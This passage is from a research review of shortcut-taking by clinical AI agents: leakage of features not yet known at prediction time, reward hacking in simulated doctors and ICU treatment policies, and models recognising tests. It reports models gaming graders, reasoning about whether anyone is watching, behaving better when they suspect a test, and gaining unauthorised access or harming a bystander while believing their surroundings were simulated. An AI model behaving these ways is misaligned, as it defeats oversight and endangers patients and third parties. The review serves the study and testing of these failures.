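Claude Fable 5.1 is the exception. It confirmed that the leaking columns raised AUROC but left them out because nobody would know their values at admission, even when its instructions didn't mention admission. Bao and colleagues ran it through a chat interface with different tools, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others. An earlier Claude model used leaking columns in all four of its unconstrained runs, but it had a different version of the task, so the difference between the two models doesn't measure progress.

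Bao and colleagues did not give these models real patient records, because that would have meant sending patient data to outside companies. Instead, they ran small open models on local machines, three times on MIMIC-IV and once on the Chinese data. In the Chinese run, Qwen2.5 14B selected leaking fields and reached an AUPRC of 0.28, which fell to 0.14 without them. It dropped those fields when the researchers told it to predict at admission. The study is therefore strong evidence that optimisers exploit leaks in real records, but only indirect evidence that leading language models do.

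### Misspecified objectives and disregarded instructions

The leaks that occurred when no prediction time was stated are cases of objective misspecification. In the runs that Bao and colleagues observed, adding one sentence stopped DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-astra from leaking.

In August, DeepSeek V3 received that instruction and still leaked in nine runs out of ten, which is closer to specification gaming. On the same ten versions of the task, the instruction stopped six of GPT-4o's leaks but only one of DeepSeek V3's.

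These counts do not show why the models disregarded the instruction. A model might recognise that length of stay is unknown at admission and use it anyway, or it might fail to recognise this. In a third condition, Bao and colleagues also warned the agents that a verifier would audit their work for leakage, and DeepSeek V3 leaked in five runs and GPT-4o in none. The warning did not name any fields, so the models may already have been able to identify at least some of the leaks. Transcripts of their reasoning would be better evidence, but only summary counts survive from August.

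The September runs have complete logs, and no model in them leaked after the explicit instruction. The software around the models changed along with the models, so this result doesn't show that newer models always obey. After 9 of 20 runs in a first batch with DeepSeek ended without a readable answer, Bao and colleagues raised the agent's step limit from five to eight and treated the next batch as the main result. The readable runs in the first batch had shown the same pattern, with leaks in all three runs without the instruction and in none of the eight with it.

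Ten runs are also too few to establish that a model never leaks. If a model leaks in none of *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% interval for its true rate is

$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

With no leaks in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate extends up to 31%, so the September results are compatible with a model that leaks nearly a third of the time despite the instruction. For Claude Fable 5.1's three runs, the upper end is 71%. Bao and colleagues would need 72 runs without a leak to bring it below 5%.

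### Renamed columns and false declarations

A developer might try to prevent leaks by blocking columns with suspicious names, such as "length of stay". Bao and colleagues tested this by changing only the column names in the synthetic task. In one version, every column had an uninformative label such as "f_01". In another, the leaking columns had names that suggested admission data, such as "severity_index" for length of stay.

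| Column names | Forward selection takes leaks | Name filter detects them | Provenance check detects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Uninformative | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Misleading | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Forward selection does not use column names, so renaming could not affect its choices. The name filter failed because it relies only on those names. The provenance check uses when each source column becomes available, which renaming does not change. It also caught leaks inside computed features, whether or not the agent had declared their sources.

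Column names may matter more to language models. Qwen2.5 14B, with no instruction about timing, leaked in three of five usable runs with the original names and in all five with the other two sets. The sample is tiny, but a model can hardly follow an instruction to ignore later information if it can't tell which columns contain it. Bao and colleagues have not repeated the renaming test with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash or GPT-6-astra, so those models' good results under instruction may depend partly on readable names, which real hospital databases don't always have.

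The provenance check accepts whatever sources an agent declares, so if an agent computes a feature from length of stay but declares that it came from age, the feature passes. Developers can reduce this risk by extracting the sources from the code the agent ran. Even then, the check misses leaks that arise while the agent prepares the data, for example when it rescales a column using patients from the test set. It also can't detect mistakes in the labels that define when each field becomes available.

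The check made no errors on 90 submissions that Bao and colleagues constructed. When they deliberately made it miss a fifth of leaks, at least one leak remained in 60% of runs. Each submission had three leaking columns, and the check could miss any of them.

### Repairing a leaking model

The provenance check can also be part of a repair loop, in which an agent receives the check's results, revises its choices and submits again. In the August experiment, this reduced leaks to 0 of 10 for both DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o.

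Bao and colleagues tried four kinds of feedback with Qwen2.5 14B, in three runs each. The model never removed all its leaks when they only asked it to try again or only told it that it had failed. It removed them all in every run, after one round, when the feedback named the leaking fields or stated the principle that inputs must exist at prediction time. When given only the principle, it also discarded some legitimate fields in two runs, and its average AUPRC was 0.226 instead of 0.261.

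This repair did not need a language model. A short program that deletes every flagged field and refits the prediction model also removed all the leaks, with an AUPRC of 0.277 in a separate set of ten runs. Bao and colleagues suggest that an agent might still help with problems that require changing the whole plan, but they did not test this.

### A planted fault that the real hospitals mostly lacked

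The synthetic task contains another planted fault. Some patients at one invented hospital have diagnosis codes that never appear in the training data, and their deaths are unrelated to any of the inputs. Two otherwise sound models performed close to chance on these patients, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.49.

Bao and colleagues looked for the same fault in the Chinese records by training on all but one hospital and testing on the one left out. About a quarter of the patients had unfamiliar codes, but the AUROC for these patients was between 0.84 and 0.96, and the collapse did not occur at any of the 12 hospitals. A developer who relied on the synthetic task would have expected unfamiliar codes to cause much more trouble than they did at these hospitals. A severe failure is still possible. In the team's separate study of readmissions, a model that scored 0.889 overall at one hospital scored 0.478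 for patients with one particular code.

### Correct answers from forbidden shortcuts

Agents can also take shortcuts when they investigate a patient's record rather than build a model. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about real patients in MIMIC-IV, with 25 types of question and 30 patients for each type. One type asks whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agents used tools to search the record and answered "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous".

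Here the agent is looking back at a completed stay, so discharge codes are not a leak, though they can still be weak evidence. For each type of question, clinicians listed three to eight things the agent must not do, such as infer an outcome from an administrative code alone or treat the time of an order as the time of the procedure. A language model, GPT-5.5, then checked each agent's report and tool-call log for violations.

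Chatrath and colleagues scored each system twice, first counting all correct answers and then only those reached without a prohibited shortcut. The second score was 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points lower. Five of the 16 systems are shown here.

| System | Correct answers | Correct without a prohibited shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 65.6% |
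| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% |

About one in five of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers involved a prohibited shortcut, compared with one in sixteen of GPT-5.5's. A hospital that counted only correct answers would see little difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.5's top ranking deserves some caution because GPT-5.5 was also the judge, and one of the three AI systems that voted on the reference answers was based on it. Clinicians agreed with the reference in 64 of 70 sampled cases that had a majority answer, but they worked from the three systems' reports and did not search the records themselves. These problems affect the ranking more than the finding that every system took prohibited shortcuts.

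In one case, the question was whether the record established what had triggered confusion in a patient who arrived with cirrhosis. In a shorter account of the benchmark, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) explain that the patient had stopped taking a medicine that clears toxins from the body, which is a plausible trigger. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen, and an infection there would have been the most dangerous possibility. Nobody had sampled the fluid, so the right answer was "not enough data".

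Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, some with 95% or 100% confidence. Seven of them answered that the fluid was not infected, based on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray. Only GPT-5.6 Sol's response mentioned that the hospital should have investigated further, but its answer was still "no". The three systems that answered correctly did none of the checks the clinicians had required, so they may have been right by luck.

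This was part of a wider pattern. When the reference answer was one of the two uncertain ones, systems gave a definite answer in 21% to 55% of cases. When the record supported a definite answer, they expressed uncertainty in only 7% to 17% of cases. These rates don't apply to ordinary hospital work, because Chatrath and colleagues deliberately included many cases with missing evidence, conflicting notes and misleading codes.

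The agents received the clinical question but not the list of prohibitions, which was used for grading. Most of these shortcuts are therefore better evidence of poor investigation than of disobedience. The study also has no synthetic cases for comparison, so it can't show that the same agents would have behaved better on invented patients. But the cirrhosis case depends on a test that nobody did, so it could not arise in Murphy and Saenz's simulator, where every finding already has a value.

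### Reward faults that simulation can reveal

Some faults do appear in simulation, especially those in a reward or an automated judge. Developers include both in the simulator, so a system can exploit them there without encountering an unexpected field in a real record. For example, Murphy and Saenz's agents learned to stop after one question.

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DOCTOR-R1*, used simulated patients to train a model to question and diagnose patients. They trained the doctor from Qwen3-8B, a small model that also played the patient and the judge. After each turn, the judge scored the doctor on eight qualities, including safety, accuracy and empathy. An unsafe or inaccurate turn received a fixed penalty. Otherwise, the reward was a weighted average of the eight scores.

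Such a reward encourages the model to express sympathy at every turn, even when it has just done so. On MAQuE, a test of medical conversations, Doctor-R1 scored 93.8 for empathy, up from 43.2 before training. A version trained without the per-turn reward scored 63.2. Accuracy rose much less, from 49 to 60. The empathy score cannot distinguish well-judged sympathy from stock phrases repeated to raise the score. Five people without medical training also preferred Doctor-R1's conversations for empathy, which suggests that the improvement was not just an artefact of the automated judge. Developers could check the simulated conversations for repeated phrases without involving real patients.

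Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two clearer faults in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Their data were partly real. They trained a model on 959 published pathology cases, of which 287 included real results for follow-up tests, and a simulator supplied results that the reports lacked. The model proposed a ranked list of diagnoses, and a larger language model checked whether the right one was there. If it was at position *i* in a list of length *n*, the reward was

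$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

and otherwise zero. The constant τ controls how quickly the reward falls with rank. This formula favours short lists with the right diagnosis near the top, but the penalty for a long list can be very small. At the value of τ that Hua and colleagues used for a patient's initial information (0.8), a model with the right diagnosis in first place earns 0.715 for a list of five and 0.713 for a list of ten.

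Models learned to add rare diseases to every patient's list of possible diagnoses, in case one was right. Hua and colleagues attribute this to unusual cases in the training data. Models also gave diagnoses so vague that the checker accepted them as matches for many different diseases. Because vague answers exploit the checker, they could appear with real or invented patients. Adding rare diseases helps only if the cases include enough of them, and published case reports probably contain more than an ordinary hospital sees.

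Hua and colleagues added a penalty for diagnoses that contradict the facts of the case, such as a disease that the patient's sex rules out. To catch vague answers, they compared each diagnosis with the wrong alternatives that the original doctors had considered. A diagnosis that also matches most of these alternatives is too broad to be useful. Only 384 of the 959 cases listed such alternatives, so they could not make this comparison for most of the training data. They don't report how often either fault occurred before or after the penalty.

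A third fault comes from rewards for keeping a patient stable. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) studied rewards for choosing treatments in intensive care, using real records of patients with sepsis, on ventilators or on dialysis. Developers often combine a large reward for survival with a smaller one for good vital signs at each step. If a policy scores one point for every stable hour, it scores three times as much by keeping a patient stable for 72 hours as by discharging the same patient after 24. The policy can therefore score higher by keeping the patient stable without helping them recover.

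Xu and colleagues instead reward changes in a health score Φ, so that each step earns

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where *s*<sub>t</sub> is the patient's state at step *t* and γ is a discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, the steps add up to the final health score minus the initial one, so a patient who stays the same earns nothing however long the stay. Xu and colleagues also make the health score decline over time, which turns waiting into a loss, and subtract a cost for each treatment.

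Xu and colleagues have only indirect evidence that the usual rewards cause this behaviour. They calculated how each reward would have scored past treatment; no policy treated a patient, and they did not observe one prolonging a stay. The combined rewards tracked survival well but efficient improvement badly, and from this they inferred that a policy would learn to collect points for stability.

They also cite the estimated values of the resulting policies, where higher is better. For ventilation, the policy from the combined reward scored −24.3, compared with about −18.4 and −19.0 for two versions of their own method. For dialysis, it scored −35.6, between their two versions' −34.7 and −39.5, and all three estimates are very uncertain. The dialysis figures therefore do not support the explanation. A simulator could test the explanation more directly if its patients can remain stable without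 recovering, because developers could then see whether a policy keeps them in intensive care.

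## The same system tested on synthetic and on real cases

Two studies from 2026 tested the same language models on invented and real patient cases, and both found worse behaviour on the real ones. This is fairly direct evidence that good results on synthetic cases may not carry over to real ones. But neither study offered the models a known shortcut, so they cannot show whether shortcuts were the cause.

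### Safety instructions that worked only on invented patients

Developers often try to make clinical AI safer by adding written instructions to the prompt, and they usually test the instructions on synthetic cases. In 2026, Aman Sharma tested such instructions on 400 synthetic vignettes and 400 real summaries of intensive-care stays. Half of the summaries came from MIMIC-IV and half from eICU, a database that covers many American hospitals. Sharma tried four sets of instructions with four families of model, in pipelines where several language-model agents work on the same patient. Three sets drew on published guidance from the US standards agency NIST, the Coalition for Health AI and the World Health Organization (WHO). Sharma devised the fourth, called GAIF-4.

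The main outcome was the "Emergent Misinformation Rate". According to The Pioneer's *AI teams in hospitals may turn risky, says study*, a news report on a companion study, Sharma looked for clinical recommendations that the agents produced together but that no individual AI output contained. For example, if one agent recommends a blood thinner, another recommends a scan, and the combined plan includes a second blood thinner, the second one counts because neither agent suggested it. Such recommendations appeared in 30% to 56% of cases in the companion study.

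Despite the measure's name, a new recommendation doesn't have to be false to count. Sharma elsewhere describes the measure as tracking "spontaneous content emergence", so a sensible precaution that the agents reached only together would presumably count too. In the companion study, separate AI evaluators judged 70% to 87% of the additions to be clinically dangerous.

The WHO-derived instructions cut GPT-4o-mini's rate by 48% on the synthetic vignettes but raised it on real records. The table shows their effect in all six comparisons on real data. The effect size *d* is the difference measured in standard deviations.

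| Model | Real records | Change in rate | *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | MIMIC-IV | +32.4% | 0.58 | < 0.001 |
| GPT-4o-mini | eICU | +41.6% | 0.68 | < 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MIMIC-IV | +9.9% | 0.34 | 0.0006 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | MIMIC-IV | +8.6% | 0.49 | < 0.001 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | MIMIC-IV | No significant change | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | eICU | +10.3% | – | 0.044 |

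Sharma required a *p* value below 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, because there were six comparisons. The last result is therefore not significant. None of the instruction sets significantly reduced the rate in any of the six comparisons. If the percentages are relative changes, a GPT-4o-mini pipeline's rate of 40% would fall to about 21% on the vignettes and rise to 53% on MIMIC-IV.

Sharma compared each pipeline with and without the instructions on the same kind of record. If real records are harder, that alone would raise the rate in both conditions, but it would not turn a benefit into a harm. The instructions could still interact with some other feature of the records. For example, intensive-care patients have many problems and take many drugs, and an agent told to be careful may respond by adding precautions. Sharma tested one explanation of this sort, that wordier answers had inflated the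 measure, and found no support for it.

The increases all come from Sharma's wording of the WHO guidance, and another wording might have worked better. Sharma also devised the measure, which is one of four in GAIF-4, and disclosed having written GAIF-4 as a competing interest. The results are not favourable to GAIF-4, which, like the rest, produced no significant reduction on real records. Still, another team should repeat the test with its own measure, ideally one that counts only harmful additions.

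An earlier study, *Multi model assurance analysis*, tested six language models on 300 vignettes written by researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York. Each vignette contained one made-up detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist, and the researchers measured how often the models elaborated on it. A short warning in the prompt cut these errors nearly in half, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, and the team planned to repeat the test on real, de-identified records. GPT-4o-mini's 48% improvement in Sharma's study was about as large, but it did not hold when the model was tested on real patients' cases.

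### False advice inside discharge notes

In February 2026, a Mount Sinai team led by Mahmud Omar published a much larger study of whether language models notice false medical advice. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*, a commentary on the study, gives its size as 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. (The hospital's own announcement mentions nine models and more than a million prompts.)

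The false advice came from three sources. In *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians took real discharge notes from the MIMIC database and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each. Physicians also picked 140 health myths from more than 760 posts on public forums. The third source was a set of simulated vignettes (300, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*) that two physicians checked.

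HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that, with a neutral prompt, the models accepted false advice in 46.1% of cases when it was in a real discharge note and 8.9% when it came from social media. The average across discharge notes, social media and simulated vignettes was 31.7%, or 50,108 of 158,000 prompts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the rate for the vignettes only as "low", so the rate was clearly higher for real notes than for vignettes, but the size of the difference is unclear.

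A developer who tested these models only on vignettes would have been too optimistic about their performance on discharge notes. The models also differed widely. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, accepted 10.6% of false statements overall, the lowest rate among models that gave usable answers, while Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model, accepted 63.6%.

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, thinks the models respond more to how a claim is written than to whether it is true. Some of the evidence supports him. The team showed the models each false claim again with various arguments attached, changing the wording but not the claim. Adding that many people agreed with the claim lowered acceptance to 11.9%. Adding that a senior clinician endorsed it raised acceptance slightly, from 32% to 35%, according to Science-Based Medicine.

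The comparison between discharge notes and other sources is weaker support, because the claims were different. The physicians wrote new falsehoods for the notes and took the myths from forums, although Science-Based Medicine describes them as the same claims in another style. One fabricated note told patients to avoid citrus fruit before laboratory tests, while one of the myths recommended rectal garlic. A model needs less medical knowledge to reject the garlic advice, whatever style it is written in.

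The errors in the real notes came from the researchers, so the study measures how models handle invented mistakes in authentic text. Mistakes that hospital staff make might be easier or harder to spot.

### Simulated patients and human readers

Developers can also replace the people in a test with language models. For example, a hospital might have one model write discharge instructions and ask a second, posing as a patient, whether the instructions are clear. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such simulated patients with people.

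One study used four real discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. Ninety-nine people from an online panel each read three of the summaries and answered ten questions per summary. Four language models answered the same questions after being told to take on an identity, such as a 25-year-old man with little education.

Several questions were about whether the reader could find a particular fact. On three of the four summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered that it could, but 54% to 87% of people chose "not provided". A hospital that relied on this simulated patient would have missed most of the confusion. All four models tended to overestimate how easily people find information.

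Some of the errors made the summaries look worse. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 posed as a person with little education, it rated the summaries as less clear than such people did. For three of the four summaries, their most common rating was "very clear", even though many readers could not find the facts in them.

To see how much disagreement is normal, Ma and colleagues randomly split the people in half and compared each half's most common answers. On factual questions, the two halves of the less educated group differed by an average of 0.44 steps on the answer scale, while the models differed from that group by 0.66 to 0.91. On questions about how clear the summary felt, the two halves differed by 0.38 steps, while the models differed from the group by 1.13 to 1.63.

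On the questions that offered "I don't know" and "not provided" as answers, Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer matched the people's 83% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The answer format may explain some of the errors, because the models had to reply with a single letter and could not express doubt. Reasoning before answering brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers on one summary much closer to the people's, but barely changed GPT-5.2's.

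The participants were not patients just out of hospital. Only one was 65 or older, and 45 said they never visit an emergency room. Ill patients may find the summaries even harder, which would widen the gap on factual questions.

### What else differs between the two kinds of case

Ma and colleagues kept the documents and questions the same and changed only who answered. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) used a similar control to test AI systems that diagnose patients. Each system worked through the same real admission twice, once with the complete record and once with the record revealed step by step, so differences between patients could not affect the result. A clinical judge scored each decision against the information available at that point, without knowing which version it came from.

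Sharma and the Mount Sinai team compared different patients or different claims, so more things varied at once.

| Study | Same in both conditions | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Models, instructions, measure | Patients, how ill they were, probably length and style |
| Mount Sinai | Models, prompts, roughly the length | False claims, style, source |
| Ma and colleagues | Documents, questions | Who answers |
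| *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* | System, patient, judge | How much of the record is visible |

Length is the easiest of these differences to control. *Multi model assurance analysis* presented each vignette in a short and a long version with identical medical content, so any difference in errors came from the number of words. Testers could shorten real notes or lengthen synthetic ones in the same way. Density is harder to control because a real note may include a dozen old, irrelevant problems that a vignette would leave out.

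Scoring can also differ between synthetic and real cases. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a prompt that asks models whether they have enough evidence to answer, and found that the improvement in safety depended on which judge scored the answers. An automated judge that misreads long clinical notes may report more errors on real records even when the model under test behaves the same. A model may also recognise an invented case as a test and answer it more carefully.

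Some comparisons show no gap between synthetic and real data. Llama 4 Maverick showed no significant change on MIMIC-IV, and Ortuño and colleagues' kidney-disease models did about as well with synthetic training records as with real ones. In *LeakBench*, a simple optimiser used leaking fields from both kinds of data. This result fits the idea that the presence of a shortcut matters more than whether the patients are real.

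### Why a higher error rate is not specification gaming

A system that games its specification succeeds at the literal task but not at its purpose. The Mount Sinai prompts asked models to point out false advice, so a model that accepted the advice about citrus fruit failed at both. This is an ordinary mistake that a student who knew too little medicine would also make.

Sharma's pipelines are harder to classify. Instructions meant to make them safer led to more unplanned recommendations instead, which counts as misaligned behaviour. But nobody rewarded the agents for new recommendations, and the results don't show that the agents followed an instruction literally while defeating its purpose. The agents may have misapplied the instructions.

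One result in the Mount Sinai study looks more like gaming. MediPhi, a model trained for medical use, accepted 0% of the false claims, but Dennstädt explains that it refused to answer almost everything. That made it nearly useless as a fact-checker. But nothing suggests that anyone had trained MediPhi to do well on this measure. The measure itself was flawed because it counted a refusal as resistance to misinformation.

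To establish specification gaming, researchers would need to show three things that an error rate alone cannot show: that a particular shortcut raised the score, that the system used it, and that the behaviour went away when they removed the shortcut.

### The experiment nobody in these studies ran

To test the claim directly, researchers would need to run one model on synthetic and real records, each with and without the same shortcut. None of the studies described so far included this experiment, although another team may have run it.

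Suppose a hospital asks an agent to build a model that predicts, at admission, which patients will die, and tells it to use nothing recorded later. The agent could take a shortcut by using a column of discharge codes, which reveal deaths. Testers keep this column in one set of real records and remove it from another. For each real record, they also make a synthetic one of similar length, density and style, with planted codes that reveal death as strongly as the real ones do. The prompt, tools and judge stay the same throughout.

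Let *m* be the rate of misaligned behaviour, with S for synthetic and R for real, 0 for records without the shortcut and 1 for records with it. Developers who move from clean synthetic records to an ordinary hospital database see only the difference between S0 and R1, which has two parts:

$$m_{R1}-m_{S0} = (m_{S1}-m_{S0}) + (m_{R1}-m_{S1})$$

The first part is the effect of adding the shortcut to synthetic records. The second is the effect of replacing synthetic records with real ones while keeping the shortcut. The invented figures below show how the same overall gap of 40 points could have three different causes.

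| Records | The shortcut causes the gap | The model takes the shortcut mainly in real records | Something else in real records causes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no shortcut (S0) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Synthetic, shortcut (S1) | 39% | 6% | 6% |
| Real, no shortcut (R0) | 2% | 2% | 38% |
| Real, shortcut (R1) | 41% | 41% | 41% |

If the results resembled the first column, developers could keep using synthetic records and plant shortcuts in them. If they resembled the second, developers would learn much less from planted shortcuts, because the model would behave well on synthetic patients even when it had a chance to misbehave. The model might be recognising the test, or honest work might be harder in messy records. If the results resembled the third column, the testers would need to go back to the real records and look for other shortcuts, or for plain mistakes that the judge had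 counted as misbehaviour.

Matching the records in pairs makes the comparison more sensitive. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* uses McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same result for both records. Suppose testers run 100 pairs, all containing the shortcut. In 75 pairs, the agent behaves the same way on both records. In 20, it takes the shortcut only on the real record, and in 5, only on the synthetic one. If the kind of record made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time.

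Well-matched synthetic and real cases would be difficult to make. Deleting the discharge codes from a real record doesn't remove every sign of how a hospital stay ended, since a nursing note may mention palliative care. A synthetic case built from a completed record can also reveal the ending, a problem that *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examines with MIMIC-IV data.

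Privacy rules probably help to explain why such experiments are rare. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* left out a MIMIC-based dataset because its researchers could not send the data to outside companies' models. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* ran every language model on the researchers' own server, as Bao and colleagues did when they used real records. These obstacles can sometimes be overcome, since the Mount Sinai team tested both commercial and open models and processed its discharge notes in a secure environment.

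*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* comes closest to the real-data half of the experiment, because it tested systems on the same admission with and without later information. *LeakBench* includes both synthetic and real patients but does not match them. A team with access to real records could start from either design and add matching synthetic cases.

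## Recognising a test, and testing on replayed real conversations

A model can also pass a test that contains a shortcut if it recognises the test and behaves more carefully than it would in real use. Suppose the hospital's testers plant discharge codes in their invented records and tell an agent to use nothing recorded after admission. The patients have names like "Test Patient 014", and all arrived on the same day. The agent writes in its reasoning that this looks like a test of obedience. It does not use the codes in the test, but it does use them on the hospital's real database, where nothing suggests a test.

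Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that someone is testing it. In this example the agent found the shortcut, which was reachable and rewarded, so planting more shortcuts would not have helped.

### Telling a recognised test from a missing shortcut

A model may pass a test because it recognises the test or because the test contains no shortcut to take. If the shortcut was missing, adding one produces misbehaviour however artificial the records look. If the model recognises the test, adding a shortcut has little effect until the records also stop looking like a test. Testers can therefore tell the two apart by varying the shortcut and the realism of the records separately, as in these invented figures for how often an agent misbehaves.

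| Test | If only the shortcut was missing | If the model recognises tests |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious test, no shortcut | 0% | 0% |
| Obvious test, shortcut added | 40% | 2% |
| Realistic test, no shortcut | 0% | 0% |
| Realistic test, shortcut added | 40% | 40% |

To isolate recognition, the testers should keep the same records and change only the cues, such as the patients' names.

Models usually recognise some test cases and not others. If a model recognises a share *a* of the cases, the rate of misbehaviour that testers measure is

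$$r_{\text{test}} = a\,r_{\text{recognised}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{unrecognised}}$$

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 1% of the cases it believes are tests and 40% of the rest. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, the testers measure a shortcut rate of 8.8%. In real use, where it believes only 5% of cases are tests, the rate is about 38%. Running more test cases of the same kind would make the testers' estimate more precise, but it wouldn't bring it closer to the rate in real use.

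*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes the realism of the task from that of the environment, meaning the simulated user and tools. AISI collected its staff's real sessions with a coding agent, then ran the tasks from those sessions and its own test scenarios in two simulated environments. If a model identifies a run as a likely test even when the task is real, the environment is probably the cause.

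Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, come close to varying opportunity alone. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model continue each one, playing both the user and the tools. This model steered the agent under test into one of three situations. In the first, the agent's password failed but a colleague's password was in a nearby file. In the second, the file the agent had to edit was locked. In the third, the user only asked questions, so any change to the code went beyond the request.

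A judge compared some of these continuations with other real sessions and picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time. The original sessions scored 43% in the same comparison, and scenarios written from scratch scored 29%. Average realism differed by less than two percentage points between the three situations, but the rate of misbehaviour ranged from 1% to 94%, depending mostly on the situation. Recognising the test can hardly explain such a range. The situations also differ in how serious the misbehaviour is, since changing code unasked is much less serious than using a colleague's password.

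### Reasoning about grading and oversight

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced where such recognition comes from in OpenAI's model o3. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI. During a stage of reinforcement learning meant to make o3 more capable, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that someone was testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

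They also measured what they call metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work when this is not part of the scenario. In one example on OpenAI's research blog, a model told not to use code considers using it anyway, then decides against it because somebody might see what it ran. A model can reason like this without deciding whether it is in a test. In real use, it may follow the rule for the same reason and break it where it expects nobody to look.

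Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. On a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming grew while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives did affect how often the model mentioned being evaluated. In another test, these mentions became much more common over training when the model learned that a score above a threshold would block its release, but not in a version where a score below the threshold would block it.

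Recognising a test does not guarantee good behaviour, because the model may guess wrongly what the testers want. On several tests, o3 often reasoned about grading and often misbehaved. The later alignment training had mixed effects. On the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. But on the test where a high score blocks release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

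Even the log result is ambiguous, because the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or may have stopped putting its thoughts about oversight into words. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet distinguish the two, so a low rate of stated awareness is weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test.

### When a model thinks that nothing is real

A model that recognises a test of its alignment will usually look better aligned than it is, but one that believes its surroundings are simulated may take harmful actions it thinks affect nobody, and so look worse than it is.

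A model may also wrongly believe that it is in a simulation. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, the model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic suspects that models may lean towards this conclusion when unsure because so much of their training takes place in simulations. It had not anticipated the incidents from its testing before release. A clinical equivalent would be a mock records system accidentally connected to the hospital's real pharmacy.

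AISI had a separate incident in July 2026, in which one of the same models, Claude Mythos 5, acted against a person who had nothing to do with the test. To investigate, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, took the model's summary of its work from just before it acted, added statements suggesting that the person was real, and let the model continue with simulated tools. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that continuing would cause harm and was outside its task. But it continued in every run, even with 16 additions. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

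Mythos 5's answers about the person therefore poorly predicted what it would do. Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently continued in situations where they said this would harm real people.

The reruns were simulations too, and models could notice this. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it recognised the simulation too often. They think Claude Opus 5.5 may have done better than earlier Anthropic models partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested. They still recommend treating harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence, since some models also describe real settings as simulated.

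### How deployment simulation works

Developers can avoid many of these cues by replaying real conversations instead of inventing test cases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, has six steps.

1. The developers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model.
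2. Software removes account identifiers and other identifying details.
3. The developers keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages, and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
4. The candidate model writes a new reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
5. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour. The developers add these to their list and fix the grading instructions, and a grading model then labels every reply. The share of replies with each misbehaviour is the forecast.
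6. After release, the developers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates with the forecast.

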